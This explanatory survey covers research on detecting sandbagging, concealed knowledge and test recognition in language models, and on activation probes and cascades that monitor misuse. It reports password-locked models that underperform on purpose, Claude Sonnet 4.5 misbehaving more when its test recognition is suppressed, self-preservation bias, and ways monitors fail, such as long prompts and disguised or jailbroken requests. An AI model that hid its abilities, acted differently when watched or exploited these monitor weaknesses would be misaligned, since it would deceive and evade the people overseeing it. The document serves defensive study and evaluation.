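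Researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators would notice sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. A "red team" prepared five models, and a "blue team" had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained them. Two of the five, named Cedar and Oak, were large Llama models that imitated a much smaller one unless a password appeared in the prompt. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had made them look suspicious. One overused double negatives, another sometimes switched languages, and the third was the small Llama model with useless layers added to make it look bigger.

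In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes, and classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar safe to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a model that really made them.

The probes came closest to catching Cedar. The blue team had trained them on activations recorded while each model made true or false statements in the role of an honest or dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar clearly higher deception scores across many tasks. But double negatives also raised the scores of an honest model, and the probes did not work at all on Oak. The team couldn't tell in advance which results were reliable, so it largely ignored them, including the correct result for Cedar.

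In the second phase the blue team could also train the models. It took one correct answer written by a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and tested that model again. This fully restored Cedar's hidden ability. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles. A check after the game showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points. Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so the training must have raised its score above the level it reached with the password.

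Training sometimes improves honest models too, so it is a poor way to detect whether a model is hiding an ability. This problem matters much less for estimating misuse. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help with an attack needs to measure its full ability, and it makes little difference whether the model was hiding that ability or had just never used it. The training requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to do it, but it doesn't require interpreting activations.

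The results depended heavily on the training example. Training against refusals recovered nothing from either sandbagger, and an example from a different task worked on Cedar but would not have worked on a model that sandbagged as selectively as Oak. Testers therefore need a correct answer to the task they are testing, which is easy to get for a programming puzzle and much harder for a weapon. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than ability a model withholds for its own reasons. They had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, so they could not estimate how often any method would succeed.

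Researchers have looked for black-box signs of sandbagging that take less work to detect. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from tests for patients who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score at about chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them. The method did not work on small language models. When told to underperform, the models tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones.

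White-box alternatives include adding random noise to a model, in the hope of disturbing the underperformance more than the ability. After the game, Taylor and colleagues added noise to activations and got ambiguous results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) instead tries to restore the ability by altering parts of the attention steps. It also cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which probes' performance varied between models and did not carry over well between types of deception.

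### Knowledge that a model conceals

A model may perform normally but deny knowing something specific. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to do this with harmless secrets. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed instructions written in a simple code but would not reveal them. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender.

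A smaller model acted as the auditor and had to guess each secret. The researchers measured how much different kinds of extra evidence improved its guesses over reading the conversation alone. The evidence included sparse autoencoder features and the output of the "logit lens", which takes the activations partway through the model and works out which words it would produce if it stopped there.

In ordinary conversations, where the model had to use its secret to reply, evidence from activations improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. The same kind of evidence from a model without the secret barely helped, which suggests that the methods were detecting the secret itself.

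But the best method overall was black-box. In "prefilling", the tester writes the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and a related trick uncovered the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The secret word was harder to uncover with every method. White-box methods did less well on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, which may leave little trace of the secret in the activations. A tester looking for dangerous knowledge inside a model would therefore do better to set a task that requires the knowledge than to ask whether the model has it.

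The white-box methods looked better in an earlier draft of the study because the researchers had trained two of the models almost entirely on material related to their secrets, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. The advantage shrank once they mixed in ordinary conversations. The secrets were also very simple, and the models had learned them in a single round of training. Knowledge that builds up over the whole of a commercial model's training might be more spread out and harder to find. Methods that translate activations into sentences might help an auditor with more complex secrets, but this study did not test them.

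Prefilling has a practical advantage as well. When Cywiński and colleagues wrote, outside auditors usually had only black-box access to models before release.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that realises it is being tested on weapons might refuse or hold back where it would help a real user. The best evidence so far concerns misaligned behaviour and comes from experiments in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found low rates of deception in the model but, according to Fortune (2025), could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests.

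Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 scenarios that researchers wrote to give the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself before an inspection. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80% of cases that the situation looked like a test. They chose fourteen directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. The researchers steered the model by subtracting each direction, in separate runs, from its activations at every token.

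All fourteen reduced how often the model mentioned a test. The most effective one raised misbehaviour to roughly 8%, while most of the others raised it to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so the misbehaviour did not come simply from disturbing the model.

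The 8% figure is the largest result from fourteen attempts, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to get visible effects, so it should be interpreted cautiously. It was still below the roughly 11% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, without any steering. In a test of whether the model would sabotage research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but also for other reasons.

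Experiments on open models have had similarly mixed results. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering made a small Llama model worse at telling tests from real use and modestly reduced its accuracy. Random directions did not reproduce steering's effects on three other tasks. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test recognition in a larger Llama-based model left its bias towards self-preservation almost unchanged, while steering the model to be more aware of tests cut the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Perhaps there was little to suppress, since words that suggested test recognition appeared in only 0.8% of the model's normal replies.

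The black-box alternative is to make tests more realistic. Testers can check their progress by measuring how well a model can tell a test from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated work inside an AI company. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects more realistic tests to help for now but to stop working as models improve. The team recommends steering because it fails in different ways from realistic tests, so each method can cover some of the other's weaknesses. But Anthropic's experiments measured what the model was willing to do, so they don't show whether suppressing test recognition would also raise its score on a test of hacking or biology.

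### From a model's knowledge to a person's ability

Even a perfect reading of a model's internals would show only what the model knows. To carry out an attack, a person has to ask for that knowledge, understand the answer, notice when it is wrong and do the physical work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) noted that this result left open whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise manage.

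*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

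Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

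In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. This is a simpler explanation for the trial's result than the idea that laboratory work depends on practical skills that text cannot teach. Newer models from 2026 were right more often, so a repeat of the trial today might well find a larger effect. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience, because they believe the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

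AI has helped novices much more with work they can do at a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. Scale Labs, which helped run the study, reports that novices with AI did better than trained experts on several of the benchmarks. These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial, since novices need more than correct answers to do laboratory work.

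For hacking, the gap between knowing and doing is smaller, because a model with the right tools can carry out much of an attack itself. AISI tests this directly with simulated networks. When Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", it found the route through the network and carried out every step itself, so the result didn't depend on whether a novice understood its advice.

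## Building a probe that recognises misuse

Once tests suggest that a model could help with an attack, its developer needs a way to detect attempts to use it for one. A second language model, called a text monitor, can read the conversations and look for such attempts, but running a comparably capable monitor on every conversation could double the cost of the service. A probe costs much less to run because it scores activations that the model has already computed. Before training a probe, the developer has to decide what it should flag.

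### The policy and the examples

That decision is written down as a policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calls this policy a constitution and generates training data from it, a method several later probes reuse. A developer who spots a new threat can then change the rules and generate new data. In an example from Anthropic, the rules allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the chemical weapons treaty.

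Rules about hacking need to be finer, because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Reflection's model Beam. Their policy always allows defensive work such as writing a patch and always forbids stealing credentials. Scanning a network is harmful only if its purpose is harmful, so the same command can be allowed in one case and forbidden in another.

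Next the developer collects examples of harmful requests, ordinary harmless ones, and harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call hard negatives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes all three for Google's model. A harmful prompt might ask how to carry out an SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a website's database. The ordinary prompts include chat and coding traffic with personal details removed. A hard negative might ask how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, or ask for a check of some code for weaknesses. Without hard negatives, a probe could do well in training just by responding to security vocabulary. The team also wrote conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several messages, and matching ones that stay innocent throughout.

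Developers have few real cases of misuse, so they generate most of the harmful examples they train on. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They disguised the prompts with translations, ciphers and known jailbreak templates. Their policy also forbade teaching the model a new cipher, which is harmless in itself but lets a user hide later requests.

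A list of prompts isn't enough for agents that work through long tasks, so Alfano and colleagues had one AI agent attack another. The attacker could send messages, change what the target's tools returned, or go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. Some targets worked in real, isolated computer environments, and others in environments that a language model simulated during the session. Simulated environments are cheaper but can become inconsistent in long sessions. The final training set had 52,387 conversations, more than half of them from actual use of deployed systems.

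A developer can start building a probe with only a handful of real cases of misuse. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the two classes equal. Model-written variations of the positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many made the probe worse. Misuse may well be harder to detect than spam, since the people behind it adapt their requests to whatever the developer blocks.

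### Labelling conversations or chunks

The simplest method is to label each whole conversation harmful or harmless. This takes little work, but a long session with an agent might contain hours of ordinary programming, one request to steal passwords, and a refusal. A single label would mark the programming and the refusal as harmful too.

Alfano and colleagues instead label chunks. A language model first divides each conversation at paragraph, sentence or code breaks, so that each chunk contains one request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then works through a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using only the conversation up to that point. If an answer is uncertain, the judge moves to more specific questions or follows both possible answers. The chunk gets a label only if every path leads to the same verdict. Chunks without a label stay in the training data as context,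 but the probe's scores on them don't affect its training.

Chunk size also matters. One chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads up to it, so a probe that flags the reasoning counts as correct. If only the command were labelled harmful, training would penalise the probe for flagging the misuse early.

The researchers trained the same small network separately on each kind of label. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only performance at false positive rates up to 10%. In one matched pair, the network trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests and 0.863 at finding harmful help from the model, while the one trained on conversation labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. The network trained on conversation labels was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947.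 Two other pairs with different training settings showed the same pattern.

Conversation labels are therefore good enough for a developer who reviews accounts afterwards, but one who wants to interrupt a harmful answer and let a refusal through needs chunk labels. Some of the advantage of chunk labels may reflect agreement with the judge, which supplied the labels for both training and testing. The judge also made mistakes. When the researchers looked at chunks of harmful conversations that the judge had labelled harmless but the probe had flagged, many appeared to be harmful.

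### From activations to a score

The developer now runs every labelled conversation through the model, with its weights fixed, and records the activations. This includes conversations that came from other models, because the probe will work only on this model's activations. In Beam, each token has 5,120 numbers at the layer that Alfano and colleagues chose, so a session of 200,000 tokens produces about a billion numbers at that layer alone. Kramár and colleagues trained mostly on short texts, partly because the activations for their longest texts did not fit in their chips' memory.

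Developers differ on which activations to record. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) join the activations from every layer into one long list. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from the separate outputs of the attention and MLP steps than from the residual stream.

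The simplest probe is linear. For a token with activations x, it computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as x. The probe multiplies each activation by the matching entry in w, adds up the products, and adds a single number b to get the token's raw score, or logit. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts a raw score s into a probability p between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, −1 becomes about 27%, and 6 becomes about 99.8%. Training chooses w, which is a direction in activation space, to separate harmful from harmless examples.

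Training starts with arbitrary values for w and b and adjusts them to reduce a loss, the binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, so only one of the two terms counts for any example. If a harmless text has a raw score of −1, the loss is about 0.3. If it has a raw score of 6, the loss is about 6, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. The training program computes the average loss over many examples, finds small changes to w and b that would reduce it, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times without changing the language model.

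Training a probe is harder when one label covers many tokens. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then the user asks for a nerve agent in one and a cake recipe in the other. The tokens in the shared paragraph have the same activations in both conversations, but they are labelled "harmful" in the first and "harmless" in the second. To minimise the ordinary loss, the probe has to give these tokens a 50% probability of being harmful, although nothing in them is suspicious.

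Cunningham, Wei and colleagues deal with this by weighting the loss at each position in proportion to e raised to the power of the raw score. If one of 1,000 positions has a raw score of 6 and the rest have −1, the high-scoring position gets about 1,100 times the weight of any other, and just over half of the total. In a harmful conversation, a low score on the opening paragraph therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, as long as the probe gives a high score somewhere. In a harmless conversation, the weighting concentrates the loss on the worst false alarm. Alfano and colleagues apply a version of this weighting within each chunk.

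### Combining the scores of many tokens

The probe now scores every token, but the developer usually needs one answer for the whole text. Taking the mean of the scores works badly on long texts, because a single high-scoring token barely changes it. If one token in a text of 1,000 has a raw score of 6 and the other 999 have −1, the mean is (6 − 999)/1,000 = −0.993, almost the same as for a text with nothing harmful in it.

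The maximum is 6, so the probe catches it. But using the maximum causes more false alarms on long harmless texts, because every extra token is another chance for one. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A text of 1,000 tokens then sets off a false alarm about 1% of the time. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the developer would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10 million per token. In practice, neighbouring tokens share a context and tend to set off false alarms together, so the true figure would probably be lower than 63%, though it would still rise with length.

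Most other designs fall somewhere between the mean and the maximum. An exponential moving average updates a running score at each token t:

Eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·Eₜ₋₁

The probe then takes the highest value of E. With α = 0.5, which both Cunningham, Peng and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues use, a single 6 among many −1s raises the running score to 2.5, and three tokens later the score is back below zero. With α = 0.1, the same token raises it only to −0.3, so several high scores would have to occur close together to set off an alarm. A moving average is also convenient while the model is still writing, because the software only has to store one number between tokens.

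An attention probe learns which tokens to take seriously. It has two lists of learned numbers. One, the query q, determines how much weight a token gets, and the other, the value v, determines what the token contributes:

score = Σ exp(q·yₜ)(v·yₜ) / Σ exp(q·yₜ)

Here yₜ stands for the token's activations, which Kramár and colleagues first pass through a small neural network. The result is a weighted average. If the harmful token in the 1,000-token text gets 3,000 times the weight of any other token, the average is about 4.3, and the probe flags the text. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the same token with the same weight gives an average of about −0.8. Attention therefore lets the probe detect a short harmful passage in longer texts than a plain mean would, but in a long enough text the other tokens can still outweigh it.

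Kramár and colleagues therefore designed MultiMax, which replaces the weighted average with a maximum. It has several heads, each with its own list v. It finds the highest token score for each head, then adds up these maximums. Extra harmless text cannot dilute a maximum, but MultiMax is still prone to false alarms, as any maximum is.

A rolling window is a compromise between averaging the scores across the whole text and taking the single highest score. The probe averages the scores within a short window, moves the window along one token at a time, and takes the highest average. With a plain average over ten tokens, a lone 6 among −1s gives −0.3, while ten 6s in a row give 6 however long the rest of the text is. Kramár and colleagues use attention weights inside each ten-token window, so a single token can still dominate if the probe has learned to give it enough weight.

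Technical words can mislead a probe, because an ordinary discussion among biologists uses much of the same vocabulary as a request for help with a weapon. He and colleagues found that existing probes often relied on a few high-scoring tokens. Their own probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows instead of taking only the top one. During training, they also penalise uneven scores within harmless conversations, but not within harmful ones, because a real attack may be spread over several separate passages.

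He et al. average the eight highest-scoring windows, but a single token with a very high score can raise all eight. The windows are 16 tokens long and move one token at a time, so the same token can fall inside 16 of them. The method caught more harmful text than earlier probes at the same false positive rate, but part of the gain may come from how it changes training.

The probe by Alfano and colleagues uses a small recurrent network called a minGRU. It reduces each token's 5,120 activations to 64 numbers, then updates a memory of 128 numbers that it carries through the conversation. The update resembles a moving average, except that the network computes a new α at every token for each number in the memory. It can therefore learn to retain an early sign of trouble and gradually discard small talk. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 5,121 for a linear probe on the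 same layer, and the computation per token doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer.

Memory is useful when a harmful request looks routine on its own. In one of the team's test conversations, a user describes destroying a company's billing records as part of shutting down an old system, and the harm becomes clear only over several messages. Even a linear probe has some access to this history through the language model's attention. The recurrent network adds a second memory, which training can devote entirely to detecting misuse.

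The language model itself can also combine information from across the prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried adding a question to the end of the prompt about whether it contains harmful biological information, and reading the activations at the last token. The model has to process this extra text for every request, so this design takes more compute than the others.

### Setting the threshold and testing the probe

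To turn a probe's score into a decision, the developer has to pick a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but disturbs more innocent users, and no formula determines how many innocent users it is acceptable to disturb to catch one attacker. Kramár and colleagues make this trade-off explicit by giving each kind of error a weight and choosing the threshold with the lowest weighted total. They give false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on near misses 2, so one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

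They set the threshold on validation data, which is separate from the training data and the final test. The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight for near misses affected the probe's final grade but not the threshold. A developer that expects many security professionals among its users would probably want near misses in the validation data too.

Other teams choose thresholds by first setting a limit on false alarms. For several comparisons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of harmless chats. Alfano and colleagues allow the probe to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, or 1% in a stricter version. They count conversations instead of tokens or chunks because one false alarm can interrupt a whole session. This also accounts for the greater chance of a false alarm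 in long sessions. They set separate thresholds for requests and the model's replies because harmless examples of the two tend to score differently.

The final test should use data unlike the training data, because users will not stick to the kinds of text the developer collected. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another. They also kept some kinds of text out of training. For the long-text test, they surrounded short requests with code from public repositories until the prompts approached a million tokens. The harmful request could come at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. For another test, they had Gemini rewrite attacks as stories and used an automated check to confirm that the model's answers were still harmful, because rewriting can easily turn an attack into an innocent question.

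Near-duplicate conversations can inflate a probe's test score without anyone noticing. If one version of a conversation is in the training data and a slightly different version is in the test set, the probe may do well because it has learned that conversation. Alfano and colleagues therefore keep related conversations on the same side of the split. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the attacks used to test the probe came only from people whose attempts were not used in training.

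### Rare misuse and the cascade

Because misuse is rare, a probe can do well on such tests even if nearly all the requests it flags are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a probe has a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 5%. It would flag 93 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. If the developer blocked every flagged request, it would block more than 500 harmless requests for each harmful one.

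Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and about 8.5% of flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.01%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that recall stays at 93% as the threshold rises. When Alfano and colleagues moved from their 5% setting to their 1% setting, the share of harmful chunks that their probe caught fell from 93.1% to 65.0%.

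A cascade avoids much of this by having the probe settle only the requests with clear scores. The developer sets two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the request goes through. If it is at or above τ₂, the system flags the request immediately. Anything in between goes to a text monitor, which is slower and uses more computation, but makes the final decision. Anthropic compares this step to passing a case to a manager. A false alarm from the probe in this middle range uses some extra computing time but does not itself cause a refusal.

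In the illustrative example, suppose the developer sets τ₁ so that the probe sends the monitor the same 93 harmful and 49,995 harmless requests, about 5% of the traffic, and sets τ₂ so high that nothing reaches it. If the monitor catches 95% of the harmful requests it sees and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the system produces 88 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms. The combined false positive rate is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, which is lower than either the probe or the monitor achieves alone.

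Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the total compute for a two-stage cascade as the compute for the first stage plus f times the compute for the second, where f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. Suppose the first stage is a probe that adds 0.1% to the compute needed to run the main model, and the second is a monitor that needs as much compute as the main model. If f is 5%, the cascade adds 5.1%, compared with 100% for running the monitor on every request.

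The monitor's 2% error rate has to hold on the requests the probe passes to it. These are harder than average because the probe has already removed the obviously harmless ones, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too optimistic. Cascades work best when the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, which is a good reason to pair a probe with a text monitor.

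The upper threshold is hard to use because harmful requests are so rare. If τ₂ caught 40 of the 100 harmful requests directly, most of its immediate flags would be wrong if it also flagged more than about one in 25,000 harmless requests. Some developers leave it out. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a single threshold and sends every exchange above it to the second stage. The final decision combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier, so the probe's score still counts after the second stage.

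The lower threshold is the more dangerous one to get wrong, because requests that score below it never reach the monitor. In the example, even a perfect monitor could not catch the seven harmful requests that the probe missed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker needs only to make the weaker first stage classify a request as harmless with high confidence. Lowering τ₁ makes this harder but sends more traffic to the monitor, so the developer's budget limits how low it can go.

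A cascade can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one that monitors the company's internal traffic for things the models do unasked. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the flagged cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and finally people.

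## Running probes in deployed systems

A probe in a live product has to handle prompts as long as several books, produce its score without delaying the reply, and catch people who change their approach after every failure. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection have each published results for probes designed for these conditions.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for hacking help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google drew on their findings when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini. The researchers compared the probes with text monitors on ordinary traffic, near misses and several kinds of attack, using a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

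The probe the researchers chose for further study had a weighted error of 2.64%. Among the language models used as text monitors, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21% and the smaller Flash-Lite 3.71%. The researchers write in one passage that another of their probes beat all the language models, but their results table lists its error as 2.50%, slightly worse than Flash and Pro. Elsewhere they use the word "comparable", which is more accurate, especially as the margins of error are wide. The difference in cost is much clearer, because the probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

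Miss rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of attack. On harmful requests that used publicly known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. When an AI model disguised each request individually, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash 20.7%. Flash also did better on conversations that gradually turned malicious, missing 13.5% compared with the probe's 26.3%.

The probe and Flash work well together because they make different mistakes. In a cascade, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its running cost. The margins of error overlap at most settings, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving in cost.

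Long prompts caused the worst failures, because the team had trained most of its probes on short texts. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. An attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. One probe that used maximums instead of averages caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe, which uses the highest average score within a short window, missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

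Long prompts are a problem for Flash-Lite as well as for probes, and it missed 55.4% of the long attacks. Training on long prompts largely solves the problem for probes. An attention probe trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38%, but the training cost 22 times as much, and a developer would have to repeat it for each new model.

These probes examine only what the user writes. They would miss a harmless-looking prompt that led Gemini to write something dangerous.

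### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's system also examines the model's replies, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used separate language models to check prompts and replies. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. It was also vulnerable to attacks in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked dangerous on its own.

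Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to read each reply together with its prompt. Testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as with the old pair of classifiers, but the new one needed 50% more computing power. The team then put a language model that needed less computing power in front of it and made other savings, which together cut the computing power used by a factor of 5.4. Replacing that language model with a linear probe cut it by a further factor of about eight.

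The probe saves so much computing because it needs far fewer arithmetic operations than a separate classifier. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe that reads every layer needs roughly 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with only 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

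The second stage is a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. For a month from 1 December 2025, the team ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, which probably overstates the improvement. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so the clearest benefit of adding the probe was reduced computation. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that were correctly flagged, so the false positive rate may be lower.

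Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. It took 30 hours to find. No one found a universal jailbreak, which would have had to work on all eight questions.

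That is the lowest rate for any design the team tested, but it rests on a single success. At the old design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in the same number of attempts, so luck could explain part of the difference. A bounty programme can also miss weaknesses. Testers in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the version just before the probe, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

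Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues find the difference between the two jailbreaks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop ones that impair the model less.

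### Reflection's Iris Cyber Probe

The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues built for Beam, monitors long sessions in which an AI agent writes code and uses tools. The team tested it on 6,282 conversations containing 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. For comparison, they had the open model Kimi K3 judge each chunk against their cyber policy. With both monitors at the 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

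The probe's advantage is smaller than those two numbers suggest, because it also flagged 10.8% of the harmless chunks, compared with Kimi K3's 7.2%. The two were almost equal on whole conversations. The probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 92.6%, with false positive rates of 5.4% and 5.9%. Kimi K3 usually flagged conversations that contained misuse, but it missed more of the harmful chunks within them than the probe did.

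Extra false alarms do not explain the whole difference. Across all false positive rates up to 10%, the probe scored 0.884 at finding harmful chunks and Kimi K3 scored 0.781, on a scale where chance is 0.5. Training probably explains some of the difference, because the probe was trained on about a million chunks labelled in the same way as the test data, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy.

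Text monitors did better than the probe where false alarms matter most. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole. On single cybersecurity requests, the probe caught slightly more of the harmful ones (78.7% compared with 75.5%) but wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless ones.

A developer who wants to interrupt an attack also needs the probe to flag it early. Of the 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe first flagged 279 before the first harmful chunk, 1,586 during it, and 795 (28%) after it. It never flagged the remaining 168.

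The team also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Against Beam's existing safeguards, 8.27% of Shade's attempts had succeeded. With the probe added, 0.56% of attempts both succeeded and went unflagged through the end of the reply. Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful tasks, and on 16 of those 77 the probe missed at least one success. Shade had attacked Beam without the probe, so the test does not show how the probe would do against an attacker who was trying to avoid it.

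To measure the effect on speed, Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four Nvidia chips for up to 64 users at once and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users and the probe on a fifth chip, Beam's total output fell by 0.6%. But the fifth chip added to the cost, and counting it, output per chip fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the four chips, total output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

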